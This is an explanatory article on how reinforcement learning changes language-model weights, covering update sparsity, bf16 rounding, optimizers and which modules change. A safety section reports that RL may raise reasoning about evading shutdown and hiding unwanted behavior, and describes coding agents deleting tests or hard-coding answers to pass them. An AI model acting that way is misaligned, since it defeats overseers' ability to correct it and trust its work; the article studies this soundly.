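# Where reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, and which of those weights carry its behavior

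## What does it mean to ask where reinforcement learning changed a model?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, mostly to imitate existing text, but many recent models also go through a later stage called reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anyone with copies of the weights from before and after RL can subtract one from the other to see which weights changed. Researchers have done this for many models, and some have also restored part of the weights to their old values to see which behaviors disappear.

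### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of weights called the embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each made of an attention part and a feed-forward part (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A final unembedding converts the last vector into a score for every possible next token. A "26-layer model" usually means a model with 26 of these blocks.

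Each block computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier blocks have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention moves information between tokens using four weight matrices, also called projections. The query and key matrices each turn a token's vector into a shorter one, and the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much information the first token receives from the second. The value matrix extracts the information to be passed along, and the output matrix maps the weighted sum of these values back into the residual stream. In symbols, token *i* receives W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where x_j is the vector of token *j* and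 A_ij is the strength of the match between token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key. The query and key matrices therefore determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information is passed. Each set of four matrices forms a "head", and a layer runs many heads in parallel.

The feed-forward matrices work on each token separately. They expand its vector, typically to four times its width, apply a simple nonlinear function and shrink it again. In the classic design, they have about twice as many weights as the four attention projections. Normalization steps, which have very few weights, rescale the vector before each part processes it. A module is any one of these matrices or a natural group of them.

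Because everything passes through one running sum, changing the weights of layer 5 alters the input of every later layer, even if the weights of those layers stay the same. The effect of a weight change can therefore show up many layers later.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with saved copies of the weights ("checkpoints") along the way. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Smaller rounds on selected and longer documents followed. Next came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For the "Think" models, the team then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better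 and worse answers, before starting RL.

The team also trained an "RL-Zero" variant, which skips the middle stages and goes straight from pretraining to RL. To find out what RL changed, one has to compare the final weights with those of the base model, meaning the model just before RL. That is the pretrained model for RL-Zero, but for Olmo 3 Think it is the model after SFT and DPO. Comparing Olmo 3 Think with its pretrained weights would wrongly attribute the changes from those stages to RL.

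In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained on human preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from an automatic check, such as testing whether a mathematical answer equals the known one or running a program against its tests (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*).

Policy-gradient methods turn those scores into changes of the weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used one, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments. The software scores every answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. For every token of every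 answer, the software then computes which way to move each weight to make that token more probable. It nudges the weights that way for answers that scored above the group's average and the opposite way for those below it. Two further terms keep each step small and discourage drift from a reference model. If all the answers in a group earn the same score, they all end up at zero after the average is subtracted, and the model learns nothing from that question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) aims to fix this weakness.

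*DeepSeekMath* uses a common formula to show that SFT and GRPO follow the same kind of gradient. SFT gives every example the same positive coefficient and takes its examples from a fixed collection. GRPO trains on text the model has just written (on-policy data), and it makes some of that text less likely.

### The update, and ways of taking part of it back

θ_base denotes the weights just before RL, and θ_RL denotes the weights after it. The update is the difference, Δ = θ_RL − θ_base. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) define update sparsity as the share of weights whose value is the same before and after RL. They stress that it describes the update and not the model, so a model with almost no zero weights can receive a very sparse update.

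Once Δ is in hand, one can add back only some of it. Uniform interpolation sets the weights to θ_base + αΔ, with a single number α for the whole network. At α = 0 this gives the base model, at α = 1 the trained one, and at α = 0.5 a model halfway between. An α above 1 goes past the trained model, which is extrapolation. Partial interpolation uses a different α for each layer, module or other group of weights. Suppose a network had just four weights, two in each of two layers:

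| Version | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50, −0.20 | 0.10, 0.80 |
| After RL | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.10, 0.60 |
| Update Δ | 0, +0.10 | 0, −0.20 |
| Uniform interpolation, α = 0.5 | 0.50, −0.15 | 0.10, 0.70 |
| Extrapolation, α = 1.5 | 0.50, −0.05 | 0.10, 0.50 |
| Partial interpolation, α = 1 and 0.5 | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.10, 0.70 |
| Layer stitching, α = 1 and 0 | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.10, 0.80 |

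Two of the four weights did not change, so the update sparsity is 50%. The last row, with every α equal to 0 or 1, describes a model built from whole layers of two checkpoints.

Such mixtures usually work when the networks share a starting point, although it isn't obvious that they should. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind method for combining RL-trained models, relies on the empirical finding that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to perform well all along the straight line between them. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives both the uniform formula and the version with a separate α for each block of layers. In its experiments on a 26-layer model, mixing back the early, middle or late layers gave visibly different results.

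### Changed, needed, or responsible

"Where did RL act?" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Subtracting a model's weights before reinforcement learning from its weights afterward shows which ones changed. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 5% to 30% of the weights change, though the count depends on how one treats rounding. Subtraction needs no further training or test of behavior, but for that reason it cannot distinguish a weight that matters from one that merely drifted.

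Finding out which weights training *needs* to change requires training again. Mukherjee and colleagues marked the weights that had changed in a complete run, then repeated the training from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. The second model was nearly identical to the first and, on average, did as well or better in their tests. Changing only the marked weights was therefore enough, but training might also have produced the same skill by changing other weights if the marked ones had been frozen. A developer also can't identify the marked weights this way without first doing a complete run.

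To find which changed weights *cause* a given behavior, the experimenter restores some of the finished model's weights to their base values, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the behavior remains. Suppose restoring layer 2 of the toy network stops it from padding its answers, while restoring layer 1 makes no difference. Both layers changed, but only layer 2's change matters for padding, and the result could be reversed for another behavior. A change can also be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it. Adding only one layer's change to the base model may not produce the behavior, because that layer may depend on input that only another changed layer supplies.

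### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's behavior includes both its capability, which is what it can do, and its disposition, or propensity, which is what it does when several options are open to it. For example, a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, might be asked to fix a failing test. It may be equally able to repair the faulty function, delete the test, or write a special case that returns the expected value. Two agents of equal skill can differ a good deal in which of these they do, and the difference matters to whoever owns the code.

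In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) produced such a difference on purpose. They trained several copies of one SFT model on programming problems, with rewards of varying strictness. The lenient rewards accepted any program that passed tests with small inputs, so slow brute-force solutions counted as correct. They then ran every copy against the full tests. On hard problems, the leniently trained models more often ran out of time or memory and the strictly trained ones more often gave wrong answers, while the share of problems solved barely changed. With a hundred times the time limit, between 16% and 40% of the programs that had hit a limit passed every test, which fits a habit of writing correct but slow code. Others contained bugs that the time limit had hidden, so the two kinds of failure were not fully separate.

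For AI safety the dispositions of most interest are agentic ones, tendencies to pursue goals over many steps, for example by persisting, seeking reward or taking actions nobody asked for. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they measure it relative to skill:

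GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's own skills allow − random result)

A model that uses its full ability scores 1 for goal-directedness, whether it is weak or strong. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. Models that estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task often took too few readings when they also had to build the tower. Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now only of historical interest, but the definition is still useful.

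Dispositions are also harder to observe than skills, because different dispositions can produce the same output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model that comes to believe its grader prefers a certain style of Python and starts writing in that style. The model may be trying to get a higher grade, or it may have inferred that the user would like that style too. Telling these apart requires giving the model conflicting beliefs about what the grader and the user prefer, then seeing which preference it follows. Regulators also distinguish dispositions from skills. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities.

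### Why anyone would want to put weights back

The safety worry is that RL, by rewarding outcomes, strengthens whatever patterns of reasoning are good at achieving them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a forum essay, argues that in capable models such reasoning tends to arrive at the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, whatever the final goal. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for a system to use unsafe means to pursue a long-term goal.

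The evidence that RL has this effect is mixed. Alparslan and colleagues gave 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behavior to successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The share of answers that a judge model marked as showing such reasoning was 25.0% after SFT, 38.2% after DPO and 46.1% around step 200 of RLVR, but fell to 11.8% by the end of RLVR. The early rise within RL is weakly supported, since it amounts to six prompts out of 76 and two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The later fall is better supported, and it is twice as large when measured from the DPO model, where RL began, as when measured from the SFT model. These results cover only one model family and one benchmark, so they don't settle the question, and training a model to answer questions is milder than training an agent to finish long tasks.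 The case for intervening in the weights afterwards therefore depends on whether a given RL run has made the model more goal-directed than its developers want.

Moving the weights part of the way back to the base model takes little compute and works very well for some faults. Pandey, in *Cheap Forgetting*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on text with 100 planted number strings and could extract 97% of them. Halfway back, at α = 0.5, none could be extracted, and the model predicted unseen text as well as the base model did. But the fine-tuning had made general prediction worse, so moving back sacrificed nothing on that measure. After RL, moving back usually undoes some of the improvement too. Ramé and colleagues found that reward falls as α goes from 1 towards 0, and Lin and colleagues found that moving back restores older skills such as translation but loses some of the reward. When the reward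 counts correct programs or correct answers, a lower reward means the model has become worse at producing them.

That tradeoff is the reason to ask whether only some weights need to be moved back. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, subtracting a suitable direction from the weights reduced the sycophancy that fine-tuning had introduced and kept the gains on the task, which is encouraging. But sycophancy is a narrower trait than goal-directedness, and the persistence that makes an agent troublesome may be part of what makes it good at long tasks. A well-chosen set of α values could reduce the unwanted tendency and spare the skill if the two depend on largely different weights, but if they depend on the same weights, choosing layers or modules will do little better than scaling down the whole update.

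## How many weights does reinforcement learning change, and how much of the count is rounding?

In May 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten released language models with their base models and found that most of the stored weights were the same in both. Other groups have since counted the changed weights with a stricter test, and one has also examined the high-precision copy of the weights that software keeps during training. In that copy, almost every weight changes at almost every step. The two results are compatible because the model runs on a rounded copy of those weights, and rounding can hide small changes.

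### The first count

Written as a formula, update sparsity is

sparsity(θ_base, θ_RL) = 1 − ‖θ_RL − θ_base‖₀ / n

where n is the number of weights and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. In practice, Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. They took this tolerance from a default in PyTorch, a widely used software library, to allow for the limited precision of 16-bit numbers.

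Training, which used seven algorithms across the ten models, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights unchanged. The two highest figures, 96.0% and 95.2%, are for models trained with KTO and DPO. These methods, like ORPO and SimPO, usually train a model on a fixed set of answers that people or programs have already judged, and many researchers would not call them RL. Only four of the ten models learned from answers they wrote during training. Their figures are 68.5% for DeepSeekMath 7B (trained with GRPO), 77.0% for Eurus-2 7B (PRIME, which also scores intermediate steps), 80.8% for a Mistral 7B model (PPO, an older policy-gradient method) and 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

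DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without SFT first, for about 8,000 steps, yet only 14% of the weights changed. By contrast, the SFT stages of three other models changed 85% to 94% of the weights.

The penalty that many RL recipes include to keep a model close to its starting point made little difference to how many weights changed when Mukherjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. With the penalty, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without it. They found that training on text close to what the model itself would write had a much larger effect.

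They also followed one PRIME run through 21 saved checkpoints. Update sparsity fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and leveled off at around 80%. They estimated that about 72% of the weights never changed, 20% ended up different, and 8% changed but returned to their starting values. They inferred that RL changes only a small, consistent part of the network.

### How a 16-bit number hides a small change

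The released weights in that study were all in bfloat16 (bf16), the 16-bit format in which most current models run. A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. The exponent selects a range between two neighboring powers of two, and the fraction bits divide that range into 2⁷ = 128 equal steps. Representable values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are therefore 2^(e−7) apart, so the gaps are wider for large weights than for small ones.

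A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.031), where the grid spacing is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. The software rounds to the nearest grid value, so the weight must change by half that spacing, about 0.000061, before its stored value changes. RL runs often use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. The weight therefore needs about 61 steps in the same direction, while a weight of 0.001 needs about 4.

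| Weight | Spacing of the bf16 grid | Steps of 10⁻⁶ needed, all in one direction | Steps of 10⁻⁵ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | about 4 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.000031 | about 15 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 61 | about 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | about 244 | about 24 |

Adam's steps are so uniform because it divides a running average of each weight's recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size. If all the gradients were ten times larger, both numbers would grow tenfold and the step would stay the same. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove an upper limit on the step when there is no weight decay:

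|Δw| ≤ η √((1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂))

Here η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the two running estimates. A steady gradient gives a step of exactly η. The limit on the step is 10η with PyTorch's default values of 0.9 and 0.999, and 1.41η with β₂ at 0.95, a common choice for large models. Under the default values, even an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a burst of large ones raised the step to only 6.57η.

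These limits matter because most weights in language models are large compared with an RL step. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky found median magnitudes between about 0.010 and 0.018. They estimate that a single step is likely to survive rounding only in weights smaller than roughly 256η, or 0.00077 at their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Between 95% and 98% of the weights were larger than that, so rounding alone should hide most of the changes from any one step.

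### A tolerance that misses the smallest weights

The grid also explains why a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ misses real changes to small weights in the stored model. Below 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002, neighboring bf16 values are at most 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next grid value and still count as unchanged. A weight of 0.0003 can move by five grid values and still count as unchanged. RL changes these small weights most easily, since they need the fewest steps to reach the next grid value.

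Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the count at several tolerances in an appendix, so readers can see how much the tolerance affects it. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ makes the comparison nearly exact.

| Model | Unchanged at 10⁻⁸ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B (GRPO) | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B (PRIME) | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B (DPO) | 87.6% | 95.2% |
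| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B (PPO) | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 71.8% | 96.0% |

The tolerance makes almost no difference for the first two models, but it hides changes in more than a fifth of all weights for the last two. The appendix covers twelve models, and the four with such a large gap between the two counts all descend from Mistral 7B, which would make sense if that model has unusually many small weights. By the almost exact count, between 50.4% and 87.6% of each model's weights are unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is not among the twelve, so its 86.0% was counted only with the looser tolerance.

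*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.1% of the larger value. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than about 0.4%, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. By this test, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged in twelve RL-trained models, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three SFT models.

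Much of the drop from the earlier range comes from the choice of models, since Zhu and colleagues mostly examined newer ones. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted two of the same models with the old tolerance of 10⁻⁵. They report that 77.4% of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, where Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%. For DeepCoder, a programming model of the same size, the figures are 70.3% and 45.5%. These gaps look too large for the tolerance alone to explain. The tolerance can hide changes only in weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that just 5% of weights in a related Qwen model of the same size are smaller than 0.0016. The two procedures probably differ in some other way too, so differences of ten or twenty percentage points between counts from different papers are not reliable.

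The difference between RL and SFT is larger than this uncertainty. In the recount's best comparison, two models started from the same pretrained Qwen3 14B and reached similar scores in mathematics, but SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%. However, Wu and colleagues list an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 46.5%, so the count isn't a reliable way to tell which kind of training a model has had.

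### The copy that keeps the hidden changes

Standard training software keeps two copies of the weights, because rounding to bf16 would otherwise erase every step smaller than half a grid spacing. A weight of 0.02 would then never move, no matter how many steps of 10⁻⁶ pushed it the same way. The optimizer updates a master copy in 32-bit numbers, which have 23 fraction bits. Near 0.02 the 32-bit grid spacing is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a step of 10⁻⁶ moves the weight by about 500 grid values. Before each pass of text through the network, the software rounds the master copy to bf16, and the model computes with the rounded weights.

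Sixty small steps can thus leave the bf16 weight unchanged while the master weight accumulates them all, and a few more steps then move the bf16 weight to its next value. Some setups have no master copy and update the bf16 weights directly. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that in those setups, a step too small to change the bf16 weight is lost.

A weight could also stay the same because its gradient is zero. Miahi and Belilovsky checked this while training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. They call an update "compute-visible" if it changes the rounded value that the next forward pass uses, and very few updates did.

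### Testing whether rounding is the cause

If rounding hides the changes, larger steps should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues report that the apparent sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, though they give no figures. This is fairly weak evidence for rounding, because a higher learning rate moves weights further in any number format. The effect of learning rate also complicates comparisons between RL and SFT, since RL usually runs at lower rates. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Raising the learning rate tenfold cuts the number of steps needed to change the rounded value of a weight of 0.02 from 61 to about 6. Part of the contrast between RL and SFT in released models may therefore come from the settings their developers chose.

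A second test keeps the learning rate fixed and changes the number format. Two papers, one by Zhu and colleagues and one by Miahi and Belilovsky, cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) for the finding that sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are in 32-bit format, while task performance does not improve. Most of the weights that stay fixed in bf16 are therefore not inactive, since they change in the 32-bit format.

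The most direct test compares the weights from one training run in several number formats. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO, comparing the weights before and after each synchronization, when the trainer sends new weights to the machines that generate answers. In the 32-bit master copy, about 99.5% of the weights had changed. After rounding, 2.43% had changed in fp16 (a 16-bit format with ten fraction bits), 0.61% in bf16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The learning rate, data and gradients were the same in all four cases, so only the rounding can account for the differences.

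The result does not depend much on the algorithm. Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other RL algorithms, with a version of RL in which training and answer generation run at the same time, and with RL for agents. Between 0.60% and 0.70% of the bf16 weights changed per synchronization, with RL for agents at the top of that range. More than 99.4% of the master weights changed every time.

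These results also weaken the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL may preserve earlier abilities better than SFT because it changes far fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Models trained with RL forgot less than those trained with SFT when both had learned the new task equally well, but neither the sparsity of the update nor the size of the weight changes consistently tracked how much a model forgot. The best predictor was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the base model's. That measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

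### One step and a whole run

Both *SparseRL-Sync* and the work by Miahi and Belilovsky address a practical problem in large RL systems, where some machines train the model while others generate its answers, and the trainer has to keep sending them new weights. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the weights whose bf16 value had changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes up 14 gigabytes in bf16, this cut the average transfer to 108 megabytes, and the receiving machines rebuilt exactly the same weights. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% of bf16 weights were unchanged at each synchronization in models of 8 to 671 billion parameters.

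These figures of 98% or 99% aren't comparable with the 36% to 92% for finished models, because they measure change over very different lengths of time. If 0.6% of the weights changed at each synchronization and no weight ever changed twice, 60% would have changed after a hundred synchronizations. In fact, the same weights change repeatedly. In the run that Hu and colleagues followed, by the tenth synchronization, over 70% of the positions that changed in a typical weight matrix had changed before. Rounding alone would produce some of this repetition, since small weights change easily and a master weight close to a rounding boundary can cross back and forth.

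The share of weights that changes per synchronization can fall even as the total share changed over the whole run keeps growing. In the same study, the share per synchronization fell from about 0.75% to under 0.56% of bf16 weights within eight synchronizations. The total grew during the PRIME run, where about 7% of the weights differed between one saved checkpoint and the next, but 23% differed between the base model and the released one. Wu and colleagues saw the same gradual spread during PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

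A long run therefore tends to look less sparse than a short one. Zhu and colleagues measured sparsity in five models that began RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base, which DeepSeek had already trained with SFT. The two least sparse, at 38.4% and 36.3%, came from an unusually long training program of more than 3,000 steps on mixed tasks. The other three, trained on either mathematics or code, ranged from 45.5% to 53.8%. Data and settings also differed, so length may not fully explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Zero does not fit the pattern, with 86.0% sparsity after 8,000 steps, but it is a far larger model, and Mukherjee and colleagues noticed that larger models in the same family tended to show higher sparsity.

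### What the optimizer contributes

As far as their developers have disclosed, all the runs described so far used Adam or its close relative AdamW. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies each gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. Unlike Adam, SGD keeps no running averages and does not rescale the step for each weight. Researchers have long considered it a poor choice for transformers, but in RL with verifiable rewards it did about as well as AdamW.

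To find out which part of AdamW matters for sparsity, the team also ran RMSProp, which rescales the step for each weight but has no momentum (the running average of past gradients), and SGD with momentum, which has no rescaling. The table shows the results for GRPO on mathematics, starting from released Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained.

| Optimizer | Rescales each weight's step | Momentum | Unchanged, 8B model | Unchanged, 1.7B model | Mean score, 8B model |
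|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 91.3% | 91.1% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | yes | no | 86.5% | 86.4% | 71.1 |
| SGD with momentum | no | yes | 99.99% | 99.94% | 67.3 |
| SGD | no | no | 99.99% | 99.94% | 70.0 |

The rescaling accounts for nearly all of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it enlarges the updates of weights with small gradients, which rounding would otherwise hide, and their other measurements fit this. Midway through a coding run, AdamW was in effect multiplying most gradients by between 1 and 10, while SGD multiplied every gradient by 0.1. Where AdamW moves a typical weight by 10⁻⁶, SGD would therefore move it by 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 would need at least 600 steps in one direction to round to the next grid value, but these runs lasted about 270 steps. Only weights with exceptionally large gradients could move that far in time.

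The same pattern appeared in other settings. With PPO in place of GRPO, SGD left at least 99.9% of the weights unchanged, and AdamW left between 87.9% and 89.0% unchanged. In a 500-step run on puzzle-like programming tasks that grew harder as the model improved, SGD left 99.8% unchanged and AdamW 86.7%, and SGD scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower on average.

*Do We Need Adam?* (ICML 2026) reports in its abstract that SGD changes under 0.02% of weights. That matches the result for the 8-billion-parameter model under GRPO, but SGD changed 0.06% of the smaller model's weights on the same task and 0.16% in the 500-step run. These figures are also minimums, because the paper again uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which misses changes of a single grid value in the smallest weights. An exact count would probably be higher for every optimizer, and the proportional increase could be large for SGD.

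Even so, the experiment shows that we can learn little about RL itself from a sparsity figure. Two runs with the same starting model, data and reward reached similar skill, but one changed several hundred times as many stored weights as the other, measured by the same test.

### Untouched weights or unseen changes?

Mukherjee and colleagues described roughly 70% of the weights in the PRIME run as "untouched" throughout training. Zhu and colleagues regard the sparsity as a "superficial readout" of RL's persistent bias towards certain parts of the weight matrices. This bias depends on the pretrained model, and rounding exaggerates it by hiding the small changes elsewhere. They argue that rounding cannot fully explain the sparsity, because the optimizer works in 32 bits and small updates in a consistent direction would eventually add up to a change too large for rounding to hide.

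On the first point, the evidence now favors Zhu and colleagues. Wherever researchers have looked at gradients or master weights during RL, nearly all were active. Mukherjee and colleagues, who made the original count, now largely agree. In their 2026 paper, they write that gradients would very probably not be sparse if computers had unlimited precision, and they attribute the sparsity to many tiny updates combined with rounding. Nobody has checked the master weights of the ten original models, but there is no particular reason to expect them to differ.

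The argument that sparsity requires a bias is less secure, because updates to a weight need not keep pushing it in the same direction. Suppose each step moved a weight of 0.02 up or down by 10⁻⁶ at random. After N steps, it would typically have drifted by √N × 10⁻⁶. That is 17 × 10⁻⁶ after 300 steps and 55 × 10⁻⁶ after 3,000, both short of the 61 × 10⁻⁶ needed to change its rounded value. A weight of 0.001 drifting in the same way would typically cross its rounding boundary after about 15 steps. Random drift and rounding would together leave most large weights unchanged and alter many small ones, even if RL were not biased toward any region of the network.

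One measurement suggests that RL gradients behave somewhat like the steps of a random walk. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with SFT and with RL, using AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both. At step 50 they compared the current gradient with the running average of earlier ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. If that held throughout training, SFT's steps would add up, and a weight of 0.02 would change after about 61 steps in SFT but only after about 61², or 3,700, in RL. This could explain much of the gap between SFT and RL without any difference in learning rate. But the measurement covers only one model at one step, and the weights with the largest gradients dominate a cosine taken over hundreds of millions of weights.

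Evidence for a real bias therefore has to come from where the changes fall, not how many there are. Zhu and colleagues find that separate runs from the same base model change the same positions more often than chance would predict. Some of that overlap is expected even without such a bias, because every run starts with the same small weights, and their chance baseline does not account for this.

Stored changes still matter despite rounding, because a released bf16 model computes only with its stored weights. Changes to the 32-bit master copy that were lost in rounding cannot affect the model's answers, so RL's whole effect on its behavior comes from the weights whose stored values differ from the base model's. An exact comparison of stored values is therefore the right starting point for finding which weights carry a behavior. Finding every weight that RL moved, including those whose changes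 were rounded away, requires the 32-bit master copies from before and after training, which developers rarely release.

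## Where in the network do the changes fall, and why there?

RL changes weights in nearly every layer and every large matrix of a transformer, and no block or module consistently accounts for a much larger share of the change than the others. Within a single matrix, the changes are less evenly spread. Separate runs from the same base model tend to change the same weights, and researchers disagree about whether this comes from RL itself or mostly from the weights' initial sizes.

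### Nearly every layer changes

Mukherjee and colleagues plotted update sparsity for every layer and matrix of two models, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME. Sparsity was similar across layers and across the attention and feed-forward matrices within them. The exception was the normalization weights, which hardly ever changed. *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a system for running RL over slow networks, reports that a single training step changed 1.12% of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and that these were also spread evenly over all of its weight matrices.

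Wu and colleagues find that the amount of change in a transformer block does not depend on its depth, which matches the earlier result. They write that most updates occur in the "intermediate layers", but they use that term for all the transformer blocks, in contrast to the embedding at the start of the network and the output head (the unembedding) at the end, both of which RL rarely changes.

Rounding probably explains most of why the normalization weights barely change. Developers usually initialize these weights at 1. Just below 1, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.004 apart, so a weight there needs roughly 2,000 steps of 10⁻⁶ in one direction before its stored value changes. Many RL runs are shorter than that. The input embedding changes little for a different reason. A token's row receives a gradient only when that token appears in the text, so the rows of rare tokens barely move.

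### Do some modules change more than others?

Two papers disagree about which matrices RL changes most. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with GRPO on school mathematics and found the largest changes in the query and key matrices of the middle layers. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that RL affected the value and output matrices most. The difference would matter if it were real, because the two papers explain the effect of RL differently. Rajani and colleagues suggest that RL may teach heads to look at different tokens while passing on the same information. Runwal and colleagues suggest that RL mainly adjusts what the model reads from and writes to the residual stream.

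However, the two groups measured different things. Rajani and colleagues measured the normalized Frobenius norm of each matrix's change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rescaled to make matrices comparable), which depends mostly on the largest changes. Runwal and colleagues counted the share of weights that moved by more than 1% of their own value, a test that small weights pass more easily because they need a smaller change. If RL moved every weight in a network by 0.00005, every weight smaller than 0.005 would pass the 1% test and every larger one would fail. The matrices with the largest share of small weights would then look the most affected, even though all the weights had moved by the same amount.

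The differences are also small. The scale in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* runs from 0.00105 to 0.00140, so the most changed matrix moved about a third more than the least changed one. Rajani and colleagues used a single model, which had already been through RL with verifiable rewards, and they caution that such differences need to be checked against the noise between random seeds.

The table shows the *PRISM* counts for two models alongside an exact count for a third. (Current models often have three feed-forward matrices. "Gate" and "up" expand the vector, and "down" shrinks it.) The last column is derived from the overlap expected by chance, which Zhu and colleagues list for five RL runs. That overlap depends only on how many weights each run changed.

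| Matrix | Granite 3.3 8B, moved by over 1% | Nemotron-H 8B, moved by over 1% | DeepSeek-Qwen 1.5B, 13th block, stored value changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.4% | 5.5% | about 60% |
| Key | 4.6% | 5.5% | about 58% |
| Value | 5.7% | 8.5% | about 64% |
| Output | 5.6% | 7.2% | about 54% |
| Feed-forward, gate | 5.4% | – | about 61% |
| Feed-forward, up | 4.9% | – | about 61% |
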